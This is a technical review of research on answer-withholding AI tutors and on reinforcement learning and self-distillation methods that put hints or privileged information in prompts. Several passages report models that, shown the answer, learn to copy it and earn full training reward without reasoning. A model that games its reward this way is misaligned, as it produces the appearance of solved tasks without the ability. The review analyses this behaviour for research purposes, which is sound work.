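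Experiments that steer people towards better use of the same tool avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them the steering raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four is the Turkish trial, in which GPT Tutor outperformed GPT Base by 0.18. The methods in the other three were a structured series of prompts, written advice and a requirement to take notes. In one of the remaining two experiments, a guided tutor did no better than ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam scores. The evidence favours keeping students involved in the work, and withholding answers is only one way to do that.

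### What a guided tutor does when a student stays stuck

In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied how a tutor that never gives the answer helps students when its first hint fails. They used 1,260 conversations from a university chemistry course. The tutor, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked four scripted questions to help students plan solutions. As in the Turkish and British trials, its prompt contained the correct answers. The prompt also included instructions never to solve the problem and to give increasingly specific hints after errors.

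The researchers counted a student as stuck after a wrong, vague or hesitant answer or a request for help, and as recovered if the next reply was completely correct. Students recovered 39.7% of the time when they had just become stuck, but only 18.8% of the time after six or more stuck replies in a row. Part of this decline occurs because students with smaller difficulties recover early, leaving those with larger ones.

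To find out how much the prompt matters, Ahtisham and colleagues generated replies from two simpler tutors for 150 moments when students were stuck. One was told only to act as a tutor, and it gave a direct answer in 50.7% of its replies. The other was also told to guide the student instead of giving the answer, and it asked a follow-up question every time and never gave a direct answer. The original guided tutor gave a direct answer in 19.3% of its replies and a hint or partial answer in 39.3%. The simpler tutors used a newer model, so the prompts may not account for all of the difference.

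In one of these conversations, a student has to work out how many atoms in a cobalt sample belong to the heavier of two isotopes. The student suggests that the sample's average atomic mass is greater than the mass of either isotope. The tutor without restrictions sets up the equation and explains how to finish the calculation. The tutor that may not give answers asks how to express the fraction of each isotope. The guided tutor corrects the misconception by explaining that this average is weighted and so must lie between the masses of the two isotopes. It then asks how to use this fact to find the proportions, leaving the student to work out the scored result.

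The researchers counted any direct response to a student's question or request for information as a direct answer, even if it gave only a single fact, so the 19.3% doesn't mean that the guided tutor gave up and solved the problem that often. The tutor also didn't reliably become more specific when a student stayed stuck. After a scripted question had failed, it asked another scripted question 299 times, and students recovered in 28.1% of those cases. It addressed the student's error 88 times, and students recovered in 39.8% of those. The two groups of cases aren't fully comparable, because many stuck students had asked for help without proposing an answer, which gave the tutor no error to address.

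A statistical model that adjusts for the kind of difficulty and the stage of the problem gives similar results. When a student first became stuck, a scripted question was associated with a recovery rate 20 percentage points higher, but by the fourth stuck reply the difference had shrunk to 3 points. Over the same replies, the increase associated with addressing the error grew from 5 points to 12. Direct answers were associated with slightly lower recovery throughout, so these data don't suggest that the tutor should have given answers sooner.

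A fifth of the conversations ended before the student had started to carry out a solution. In these, the tutor and student often kept returning to which concepts were relevant. Even after moving on to strategy, they went back to concepts 60% of the time, compared with 18% in conversations that reached a solution. Human tutors in the LearnLM trial saw a similar problem. When they changed LearnLM's messages, their most common reason, in 44% of cases, was to adjust the pace, often because students had lost patience with its questions.

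Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that a tutor should increase its help in steps, much as a conventional hint sequence does, starting with questions, then addressing the error directly, and finally working through part of the solution if the student is still stuck. They measured only whether the student's next reply was correct, so their data can't show whether students would learn more from language-model tutors that did this.

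## Reinforcement learning with hints in the model's prompt

Developers started adding hints to training prompts mainly to get some successes on problems where every rollout would otherwise fail.

### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

GRPO turns the rewards of a group of rollouts into scores called advantages. If rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

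Training makes a rollout's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model doesn't change.

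A problem therefore contributes only when its group contains both successes and failures. If the model succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts is mixed in this way with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, that is about 8% when p is 1% and 99% when p is 50%. Groups that contribute nothing are common on hard problems. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems at least once in 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two variants of GRPO across training checkpoints and finds that a larger share of problems with no successful rollouts was associated with lower relative test scores (a correlation of −0.86).

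A hint can make a correct solution much easier to find. Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each half right 1% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in 10,000 attempts, but if the prompt supplies the first half, it will finish the solution about once in 100. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, prove a version of this square-root reduction in attempts. However, their proof assumes that a hint narrows the set of solutions the model samples from, and that the update then applies directly to the question without the hint. In practice, the update raises the probability of a solution given both the question and the hint. The proof therefore does not establish whether the model also gets better at the question alone.

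### NuRL and four kinds of hint

NuRL, the method in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, makes its hints before training. The model receives a question with its correct answer and writes an explanation of why the answer is right. In a second prompt, it is instructed to act as a tutor and turn the explanation into a short hint about the core concept, without detailed steps, calculations or the answer.

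The experimenters compared these abstract cues with three more revealing kinds of help. In one example, the question is what percentage of the balls handed out at a football match are yellow. The answer is 288 out of 2,007, or 14.35%.

| Kind of help | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Abstract cue | count the balls of that type, then divide by the total |
| Partial steps | the first quarter of a solution, which works out that there are 72 × 4 = 288 yellow balls |
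| Explanation | a complete solution that ends in 14.35% |
| Answer | 14.35%, with a request not to accept it blindly |

The model first trains with ordinary GRPO until its scores stop rising. After that, whenever all eight rollouts for a problem fail, the software generates eight more, seven with the hint and one without. The unhinted rollout makes it less likely that all eight succeed, which would also leave the model with nothing to learn from.

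The experiments used three small models and about 8,300 problems in mathematics and science. The table gives average accuracy without hints on six benchmarks: three sets of mathematics problems (MATH 500, MATH Hard and AIME 2024), two sets of mostly academic questions (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro), and a set of puzzles about dates.

| Model | GRPO | NuRL, own hints | NuRL, hints from OpenAI's o4-mini |
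|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 35.87 | 37.49 | 39.31 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 42.63 | 44.38 | 45.67 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 79.31 | 80.10 | 80.68 |

With their own hints, the three models gained 1.62, 1.75 and 0.79 points over GRPO. These gains are small, and nearly half of Llama's comes from the date puzzles. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, Llama's gain of 0.84 points is a quarter of a problem. Most scores are averages over 16 evaluation runs, which reduces the noise in testing a trained model but not the variation between training runs with different random seeds. On seven harder sets of competition problems, NuRL with the model's own hints again beat GRPO for all three models, by 0.3 to 1.1 points.

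Accuracy fell as the hints revealed more of the answer. Abstract cues worked best, partial steps were slightly worse, and explanations were worse still. Showing the answer itself severely damaged performance. According to *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, models that saw the answer often learned to output it without genuine reasoning, which earned full reward in training but was useless in the test.

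GRPO can strongly reinforce this through its advantage formula. If the seven hinted rollouts copy the answer and the unhinted one fails, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Each copy then gets an advantage of +0.38, while the unhinted rollout, the only one written under test conditions, gets −2.65. The update makes copying more likely, and the group contains no example of what would have worked without the answer.

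Abstract cues can also do harm when the model doesn't need them. The next table shows Llama's accuracy on MATH 500 with different rules for giving its own cues. Ordinary GRPO scored 56.92.

| When hints begin | Only after every rollout fails | On every problem |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of training | 56.06 | 53.41 |
| After GRPO has levelled off | 58.04 | 53.09 |

Giving cues on every problem lowered the score by more than three points compared with giving none. This is likely because the model practised applying ideas supplied in the prompt and got less practice at finding them on its own. Copying can't explain the drop, since the cues didn't state the answer.

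After NuRL, Llama also solved more GPQA Diamond problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Its pass@1024 was 63.6% after GRPO, 69.7% after NuRL with Llama's own hints and 95.2% after NuRL with hints from o4-mini. This is weaker evidence of new reasoning ability than it seems, because GPQA questions have four options, and a model that guessed at random would almost certainly hit every correct option within 1,024 attempts. A score of 63.6% means that the model almost never chose the right option on more than a third of the questions, and the increase shows that hints made its answers more varied. On MATH 500, where guessing is much harder, the original model already had a pass@1024 of 96.4%, and neither method raised it.

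### HiLL and the measurement of hint reliance

NuRL generates its hints once, before training, and doesn't check whether success with a hint is likely to carry over to attempts without it. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a second model to write hints while the first model learns to solve problems. Their method, HiLL, applies to problems on which all eight rollouts failed. The hint writer receives the question, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and proposes four hints. The solver makes eight attempts with each hint, and the attempts made with the best hint replace the failed ones in the solver's training.

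To choose the best hint, HiLL estimates how much the solver's success depends on it. For a solution τ, the hint reliance is

ρ = log P(τ | question and hint) − log P(τ | question)

This is near 0 if the model would have been about as likely to write the solution without the hint. Averaging ρ over the correct hinted solutions gives the reliance of the hint, which splits into two parts:

ρ̄ = log(p_hint / p) + D

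Here p_hint and p are the model's success rates with and without the hint. D measures how much the hint changes which correct solutions the model writes, and it is never negative. It follows that

p ≥ p_hint · exp(−ρ̄)

For example, if a model succeeds half the time with a hint whose reliance is 2, it must succeed at least 6.8% of the time without the hint.

Xia and colleagues call this a transfer result, but it describes the model before the update and doesn't predict what training on the hinted solutions will achieve. It also implies that a very effective hint must have high reliance. If a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 50%, its reliance is at least log 50, or 3.9. Among hints that raise success equally, the measure favours those that lead to solutions the model might have written without the hint. It is plausible that such solutions transfer better, but this needs to be tested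 experimentally.

The hint writer's reward is the chance of a mixed group multiplied by a transfer weight, exp(−ρ̂/0.3), where ρ̂ is the reliance per token (a negative ρ̂ counts as 0). Suppose one hint leads to four successes in eight attempts with a ρ̂ of 0.3, and another leads to one success in eight with a ρ̂ of 0.05. The reward is 0.99 × 0.37 = 0.37 for the first hint and 0.66 × 0.85 = 0.56 for the second. Training therefore favors the second hint, although it helped the solver less often.

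Measuring reliance per token makes long and short solutions comparable, but the bound no longer applies. The weight also does little to prevent copying. Suppose a hint raises the probability of the final answer, a single token, from 0.1% to 90%. That adds 6.8 to the total reliance, but only 0.0068 per token in a 1,000-token solution, which lowers the reward by about 2%. HiLL therefore needs a separate rule that penalises hints for revealing the final answer or key intermediate calculations.

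One published example suggests that this rule does not always keep the answer out of the hint. The problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is 25. The hint refers to a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and describes the result as "just above 25". Xia and colleagues present it as conceptual guidance, but it nearly gives the answer. Even so, the solver succeeded in only about one of eight attempts.

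On six mathematics benchmarks, HiLL averaged 24.6% accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 21.9% for GRPO, and 44.2% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 41.1%. Without the transfer weight, HiLL averaged 23.7% and 42.7%, so the weight added 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points. The weight also led to shorter hints with fewer formulas. The researchers tested the solver every 50 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best accuracy, which tends to inflate scores and makes such small differences harder to trust. Each training step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long with HiLL as with GRPO.

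The comparison includes two other hint methods, with scores taken from earlier work. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model writes its own hints from reference solutions, and this method averaged 23.9% and 42.3%. Scaf-GRPO, which moves from abstract to concrete hints, averaged 21.5% and 41.0%. This was no better than GRPO, so hints that produce successes in training don't reliably improve unaided performance.

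### How much knowledge a hint needs

In *KnowRL*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a hint affect accuracy by putting increasingly long openings of a reference solution in the prompt and measuring how often a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the answer. For most problems, accuracy stayed flat, jumped when a key segment appeared and then improved little. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern with portions of a longer reasoning trace. For 68–75% of problems, success didn't increase consistently with the length of the hint, and extra material sometimes distracted the model.

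To find the key pieces, Yu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 solve each problem and list the mathematical principles the solution needed. They checked these principles for leaks and then searched for the combination that helped the small model most. The table shows the small model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks before any further training.

| Principles in the prompt | Average number | Accuracy |
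|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.46 |
| All | 5.86 | 61.03 |
| Random selection | 2.53 | 61.21 |
| Best combination found | 2.57 | 63.90 |

A well-chosen subset of fewer than half the principles helped six times as much as the full set. The search chose each combination by its measured accuracy on the same problem, which probably exaggerates the advantage. Choosing principles one at a time works less well because they interact. A principle that seems useless alone may clarify another, so removing two can hurt even when removing either one alone helps.

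These scores measure how much hints help while they are in the prompt. After reinforcement learning with selected principles, the model averaged 70.08 without hints. A model of the same size from JustRL, a project that used a simple reinforcement learning recipe, scored 68.58. The 1.5-point advantage may come from the hints, the choice of problems or other differences in training. The evidence that a few key pieces are enough to produce successes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve learning.

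### Partial solutions that improved unaided performance

QuestA puts the beginning of a written solution in the prompt, which reveals far more than an abstract cue. The trend in the NuRL experiments would therefore suggest a worse result. Li and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 2,000 steps and tested it without hints on five sets of competition problems.

| Training | Average accuracy without hints |
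|---|---|
| No further training | 53.14 |
| Same problems, no hints | 60.44 |
| First half of the solution throughout | 60.26 |
| First half for 100 steps, then first quarter | 63.26 |

With the two-stage schedule, hints raised unaided accuracy by 2.82 points over training on the same problems without them. They also saved time, because the hinted model already reached 61.05 after 1,100 steps. As with the NuRL result, the gain is modest and the model is small, but the comparison isolates the effect of hints better than most in this area.

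Partial solutions did not always help. In the third row, showing half of the solution throughout training did no better than giving no hints. The successful schedule showed only the first quarter of the solution for 95% of training, which made the problems only slightly easier. On a set of about 26,000 problems, the untrained model failed all eight attempts on 3,812 without a hint, 3,155 with the first quarter of the solution and 143 with the first half. Li and colleagues also kept only problems that the model solved in at most four of eight attempts with the hint, so it usually still had substantial work to do.

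*POPE* (2026) likewise reports that partial solutions helped models learn to solve problems without guidance. It gives the model a short opening of the solution, just long enough for the model to succeed once. Half of the training problems have no guidance, so the model regularly practices under test conditions.

Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, argue that QuestA leaves models dependent on hints. They trained two Qwen3 models with the first half of each solution in the prompt, then tested them on the training problems. When they removed the hint, pass@8 fell by 27.34 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 10.83 for the 4-billion-parameter model. But almost any model will do better when given half of the solution, so a large drop doesn't show that training with hints did harm. Li and colleagues provide a better comparison,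 with a model trained without hints. Le and colleagues propose adding a trained vector to the model's activations at test time to reproduce the change in behaviour that hints caused during training.

### Adjusting hints during training

A hint that helps early in training may hinder it later. *Teach to Learn* (2026) reports that giving a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters several hints per failed problem raised its unaided accuracy quickly at first, but the accuracy then declined. With one hint per problem, accuracy rose more slowly but kept rising. The updates from hinted and unhinted attempts were often nearly at right angles to each other, so learning to solve a problem with a hint did little to improve performance without one. The paper's method gives hinted attempts less weight as more groups of unaided attempts contain successes.

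*ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the hint for each problem. The model first tries the problem unaided, and the more often it fails, the more of a stronger model's solution it gets as a hint. The hint forms the beginning of the rollout itself, so training can also teach the model to reproduce the hint.

They also found that in a run comparing hinted and unhinted attempts in one group, rewards for hinted attempts rose steadily while rewards for unhinted attempts collapsed. The advantage formula helps to explain why. Suppose all four hinted attempts succeed and one of four unhinted attempts succeeds. If GRPO compared the unhinted attempts only with each other, the success would get an advantage of +1.73. In the combined group, every success gets +0.77 and every failure gets −1.29, so the unhinted success gets less than half the advantage it would have had on its own, and no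 more than an easy success with a hint.

ADHint corrects this by comparing the average reward of the whole group with the average for rollouts of the same kind. In the example, the unaided success rises to +1.94, the hinted successes fall to +0.48 and the unaided failures shrink to −0.52. Two models that work with images and text averaged about two points higher with this correction and the adaptive hints than with GRPO. Three other hint methods in the same comparison scored below GRPO on both models.

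Withdrawing hints gradually doesn't guarantee that the model keeps what it learned from them. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes an experiment that included the setup for solving each problem in the prompt less and less often as training went on. The model used the setup when it was there but didn't retain the benefit, and a block of text with no useful content worked just as well. On matched data, the difference from a control without hints was 0.09, with an interval from −1.38 to 1.75.

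Hints that don't reveal the answer can also narrow what a model learns. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with versions that give the model either the key algorithmic idea for a programming problem or pseudocode. Models trained with hints reached the same performance on the training problems after 60 or 70 steps, compared with 170 for ordinary GRPO. At that level, they did about as well as the ordinary GRPO model on close variants of the problems but worse on more distant ones.

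### Revealing content or skipping the work

Showing a model the answer could do harm because it reveals too much or because it lets the model skip too much work. The NuRL comparison favours the second possibility. An answer such as 14.35% contains much less information than a full explanation that ends in 14.35%, yet the answer alone did more harm. The amount of information can't explain that ordering, although the comparison is imperfect because the explanations replaced failed rollouts instead of appearing in the prompt.

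Other results also suggest that detail is not harmful in itself. The hints from o4-mini were often more specific than the models' own. For a problem about a line that cuts a circle, o4-mini gave the exact formulas for the distance and the length of the chord, while the Qwen model only advised relating the two. The more specific hints led to higher averages for all three models on the main benchmarks, although o4-mini is also a stronger model and may simply have made fewer mistakes. In QuestA, giving the model part of a solution helped when it still had to find the rest.

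At test time, a model has to decide which idea to use as well as produce the final answer, and a conceptual hint removes the need to decide. This would explain why abstract cues lowered accuracy when NuRL gave them on every problem but raised it when NuRL gave them only after repeated failure. In the second case, the model had already tried to find the idea, and it would have learned nothing from the problem under GRPO without the hint.

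None of these experiments varies the two factors independently. Researchers could do so by giving one model only the answer and another a complete solution to a version of the problem with different numbers. The second model would have the whole method but would still have to work out the rewarded answer.

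## Experiments on what a teacher model should see

A model given the answer in its prompt can copy it instead of solving the problem. On-policy self-distillation prevents this by showing the privileged information only to the teacher. The student sees only the problem, as it will at test time, and learns from the teacher only through updates to its parameters.

### How on-policy self-distillation works

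The teacher is a copy of the student. At each point in the student's unaided answer, the teacher predicts the next token, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

If pₜ(v) is the student's probability for token v at position t, and qₜ(v) is the teacher's, the loss for an answer of T tokens is

L = (1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) · log [qₜ(v) / pₜ(v)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's prediction is from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. Suppose the student is expanding 3(x − 4) = 18 and has written "3x −". The student gives the next token a 70% chance of being "4" and a 30% chance of being "12". A teacher that has seen the solution gives "4" a 5% chance and "12" a 95% chance. The divergence is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.30) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.70) = 0.96, and reducing it makes "12" more likely the next time the student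 gets to this point.

Unlike GRPO, this method can learn from a problem even when every attempt fails, and it doesn't need a program to check answers. It also gives feedback on every token instead of one score per attempt. But what the teacher sees matters even though the student never reads it. The teacher may favour a token only because of information the student can't work out, which is the imitation gap again.

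### From a full solution to a bare category

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, varied the information given to the teacher and kept the rest of the training the same. They used about 29,000 mathematics problems with reference solutions. A much larger model, instructed not to state the answer, turned each solution into three increasingly general hints. One problem is to order 2³⁰⁰⁹, 3²⁰⁰⁶ and 5¹⁰⁰³ by size.

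| What the teacher sees | Content in the example | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | rewrites the numbers as 8¹⁰⁰³, 9¹⁰⁰³ and 5¹⁰⁰³, then compares 8, 9 and 5 | 657 |
| Named strategy | use the power-of-a-power rule to get a common exponent | 39 |
| Framing | rewrite the terms so that they differ in only one respect | 25 |
| Problem category | elementary algebra, ordering exponential terms | 18 |
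| Answer only | the correct option | 7 |

The students were three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. After up to 200 training steps, each student made 12 unaided attempts at each of 90 problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament). The table gives average accuracy, using the best of eight checkpoints for each competition.

| Student | Untrained | Full solution | Named strategy | Framing | Category | Answer only |
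|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 35.93 | 43.89 | 40.83 | 42.78 | 43.61 | 42.13 |
| 4 billion | 60.28 | 63.43 | 64.07 | 64.81 | 64.63 | 63.61 |
| 8 billion | 62.13 | 66.67 | 68.24 | 66.85 | 67.22 | 66.76 |

The best hint beat the full solution by 1.39 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.57 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, but no hint beat it for the smallest model. These gains are small (15 and 17 more correct attempts out of 1,080), and choosing the best checkpoint after the fact adds noise.

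Tian and colleagues repeated some of the training with three random seeds, which gives a better estimate. On the same measure, the framing and category hints beat the full solution by an average of 0.71 and 0.96 points for the 4-billion model, and by 0.25 and 0.49 points for the 8-billion model. Averaged over all the checkpoints, which avoids having to choose one, both hints beat the full solution in every run at both sizes, by about 1 point for the 4-billion model and half a point for the 8-billion model. They had no advantage for the smallest model. The replication did not include the named strategy, which produced the 1.57-point gain.

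The answer-only results look very different from those of NuRL, where an answer in the learner's own prompt severely damaged performance. Here, the two larger students' scores differed by less than 0.2 points between a teacher that saw only the answer and one that saw the full solution. The smallest student scored 1.76 points lower with the answer-only teacher, but still finished 6 points above its untrained score. Only the teacher saw the answer, so the students could not copy it. The prompt also told the teacher to write a complete derivation that leads to the answer, so the teacher may have favoured tokens that would belong in such a derivation.

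It is harder to say how much any of this information helped, because the main comparison has no student whose teacher saw only the problem. The teacher scored tokens in Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the student wrote in the ordinary mode. The students might have improved somewhat from that difference alone.

### Why the best hint may depend on the model

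Tian and colleagues suggest that a small model needs the full solution because it can't reconstruct the procedure from a short cue. For a larger model, the same solution may tie the teacher too closely to one derivation. This explanation fits the overall pattern, but it doesn't explain why the smallest student did almost as well with the category, the vaguest hint, as with the solution, and worst with the named strategy. Each student's teacher was also a copy of itself, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model benefits from hints because it uses them better as a teacher or because it learns better as a student.

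The loss function may also have put the full solution at a disadvantage. Tian and colleagues capped each token's contribution to the loss at 0.05 or 0.06, depending on model size, to keep a few tokens from dominating training. In the algebra example, the contribution of "12" would be 1.10, far above the cap. A capped contribution no longer changes when the student's probability changes, so it has no effect on the update. The full solution caused the largest disagreement between teacher and student at all three sizes, so the cap probably removed more of its signal than it did of the hints' signal.

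Shortening the solution explains part of the benefit of hints. When the teacher of a 4-billion-parameter student saw only the first 10% of each solution and the final answer, the student scored 63.89, between the scores with the full solution and those with the three hints. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the rest. In a check of 1,200 problems, a language model judged that 1.42% of the named strategies, 0.33% of the framings and 0.08% of the categories contained a statement equivalent to the answer.

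No kind of information was best on every task. Tian and colleagues also tested the students on AIME problems in seven other languages, graduate-level science questions and two sets of logic puzzles. At each model size, three different kinds of information each came first on at least one of these four tests. Students can also differ much more in which problems they solve than in their average scores. On one set of 1,000 logic puzzles, the 8-billion-parameter student trained with framings scored 1.7 points higher than the one trained with full solutions. It solved about 48 puzzles that the other student missed, but missed about 31 that the other solved.

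### A larger teacher that sees the answer

*DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from bare answers. The teacher was a separate 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the student was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on science, mathematics and programming data. A larger teacher can disagree with its student because it is more capable or because it has seen the privileged information. Yu and colleagues argue that the student can learn from the first kind of disagreement but can only mimic the second.

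To tell them apart, DOPD also gives the privileged information to a copy of the student. For each token y in the student's unaided answer, it calculates the gap between the two informed models:

A = |log P_teacher(y) − log P_student copy(y)|

If the informed teacher gives a token 90% and the informed copy of the student gives it 80%, the gap is 0.12. The student would also favour this token if it had the hint, so DOPD pulls the student only lightly towards the teacher. If the copy gives the token only 10%, the gap is 2.20. The hint isn't enough to make the student favour this token, so DOPD treats the gap as a difference in ability and applies the full training signal. When the copy is more confident than the teacher, DOPD pulls the student lightly towards the copy instead.

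Yu and colleagues compared five kinds of privileged information on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions in many subjects, and LiveBench, a broad test of language models.

| Privileged information | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Step-wise hints with the calculations | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Step-wise hints without the calculations | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| Summarised hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |
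| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |

The untrained student scored 60.4 on C-Eval and 35.4 on LiveBench, so training with the final answer made it slightly worse on the first and slightly better on the second. Step-wise hints without calculations helped far more than any other kind of information, but including the calculations removed the whole benefit.

Differences of about a point mean little here, because another table in *DOPD* lists 63.6 and 38.3 for what appears to be the same training without privileged information. The advantage of step-wise hints is much too large to dismiss for this reason. However, Yu and colleagues used these hints throughout their main experiments, so they may have chosen settings that suit such hints better than answers.

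The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why the answer did harm in one and not in the other. In DOPD, a copy of the student that has seen the answer also serves as a teacher for some tokens, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model may be poor at working out how to reach an answer it has been given. Tian and colleagues' smallest student also benefited less from the answer than from the solution. The experiments used different loss functions and instructions to the teacher. Tian and colleagues reported results on competition mathematics, the subject of their training data, while C-Eval and LiveBench cover a much wider range of subjects. An informed teacher could give a student habits that do little harm in mathematics but more elsewhere.

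### Gains that disappear with longer training

Looking only at a student's best checkpoint can miss damage that appears later in training. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PreSO*, trained Qwen3 models for 500 steps and tracked their accuracy throughout. They first compared a teacher that saw a full solution with one that saw a hint containing a key step or part of the derivation but not the answer. Accuracy rose from roughly 14% to above 16% and stayed there with hints, but fell to 2–3% with full solutions.

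Ordinary on-policy self-distillation was less extreme. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

| Student | Untrained | Solutions, best | Solutions, final | Hints, best | Hints, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 22.6 | 24.3 | 21.1 | 24.9 | 24.0 |
| 4 billion | 36.0 | 37.2 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 33.0 |
| 8 billion | 36.9 | 39.0 | 21.2 | 38.8 | 26.2 |

At their best checkpoints, students did about equally well whether their teacher saw hints or solutions. By the end of training, every student whose teacher saw solutions was worse than before training. Hints reduced the decline, but the two larger students still finished below their starting points. The 8-billion-parameter student with hints declined late in training under each of four random seeds, so its decline was not due to one unlucky run.

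Tian and colleagues' results show a milder version of this pattern. Their 4-billion-parameter student whose teacher saw full solutions peaked at 63.43 but fell to 60.93 by step 200, close to its score of 60.28 before training. The students whose teacher saw named strategies and categories finished at 62.59. Tian and colleagues kept the teacher fixed at the initial checkpoint, whereas in Yang and colleagues' method the teacher shares the student's current parameters. A bad habit the student acquires can then affect the teacher's next predictions, which may be one reason the decline was much steeper with that method.

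Some of the early gains don't require a correct hint. As a control, Yang and colleagues gave the teacher hints that stated a wrong answer or belonged to another problem. The students still improved a little at first, then levelled off or declined. With correct hints, they improved more and kept their gains. Short training runs could therefore make almost any privileged information look useful.

PreSO tries to preserve the gains by filtering what the student learns from a hint. Just before a model predicts a token, its internal state is a list of numbers (4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter model). PreSO measures how the hint changes this state and groups the training problems by content. Within each group, it finds the 128 directions that account for most of the change and trains the student to reproduce only the part of the change that lies along them. The idea is that a change shared by many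 related problems is more likely to reflect a reusable method than the details of one solution.

With this filter and hints, the 8-billion-parameter student finished at 46.9, equal to its best result. Even with the filter, the student finished 15.3 points lower on AIME 2024 when Yang and colleagues used solutions instead of hints. A teacher that saw only the broad mathematical topic was also less useful than one that saw a hint, although the changes it caused were just as consistent across problems. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, got good results from problem categories, but these usually described the type of object in the problem as well as the topic.

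### Does the student lose its habit of checking?

The mutual-information argument implies that an informed teacher will discourage deliberation before a choice, since the teacher already has the correct option. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) links lost deliberation to relative drops in performance of up to 17%, enough to take a model from 60% to about 50%. The models in the study reason at length before answering, so they have more deliberation to lose.

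Yang and colleagues counted words such as "actually", "reconsider" and "alternatively" in their students' reasoning. Students trained with PreSO used them more often than those trained with the other methods. Across checkpoints, the frequency of these words correlated with accuracy on AIME problems (0.80). A method that improves reasoning in some other way could also lead students to reconsider more, which would produce the same correlation.

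Tian and colleagues found no consistent link between hints and deliberation. Compared with full solutions, their best hints led to more backtracking in the smallest model and less in the two larger ones, where the hints helped most. Less deliberation may explain why long training with an informed teacher does damage, but it doesn't explain the small advantage of hints in their experiment.

### Critiques that follow the student's own steps

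A reference solution can also mislead a teacher when the student uses a different method. Suppose the solution to 3(x − 4) = 18 starts by dividing both sides by 3, while the student starts by expanding the bracket. A teacher that has read the solution may give the student's first step a low probability even though it is correct.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, replaced the reference solution with a critique of the student's own attempt. To write the critique, the model QwQ-32B compared the attempt with the reference solution, copied the student's steps up to the first error, corrected the wrong step and completed the solution in the student's style. If a student expanded 3(x − 4) = 18 to 3x − 4 = 18, the critique would keep the original equation and the decision to expand, then continue with 3x − 12 = 18, 3x = 30 and x = 10.

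The student was a 1.7-billion Qwen3 model. It trained on 282 mathematics problems and then made 12 attempts at each of 30 new ones.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct by majority vote | Solved at least once in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72 | 26.67 | 76.67 |
| Teacher sees the reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 | 86.67 |
| Teacher sees the critique | 35.83 | 56.67 | 90.00 |

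Critiques raised average accuracy by 5.27 points over reference solutions, or 19 more correct attempts out of 360. The test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy used these same problems to choose the best checkpoint separately for each measure, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

The critiques also revealed the answer. The instructions to QwQ-32B cover four cases (a correct attempt, a correct answer with a gap in the reasoning, an attempt that ran out of space, and an attempt with an error), and in all four the critique ends with the final answer. The experiment therefore compares two answer-revealing corrections. Its result suggests that a correction is more useful when it stays close to what the student has written, but can't be evidence for withholding the answer from the teacher.

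Kara and Ersoy explain the difference by examining how each kind of information changed the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens. In their examples, a reference solution lowered the probabilities almost everywhere, even in an entirely correct attempt. A critique raised them for correct steps and lowered them sharply around the error. This pattern resembles process supervision, although nobody scored the steps or trained a process reward model.

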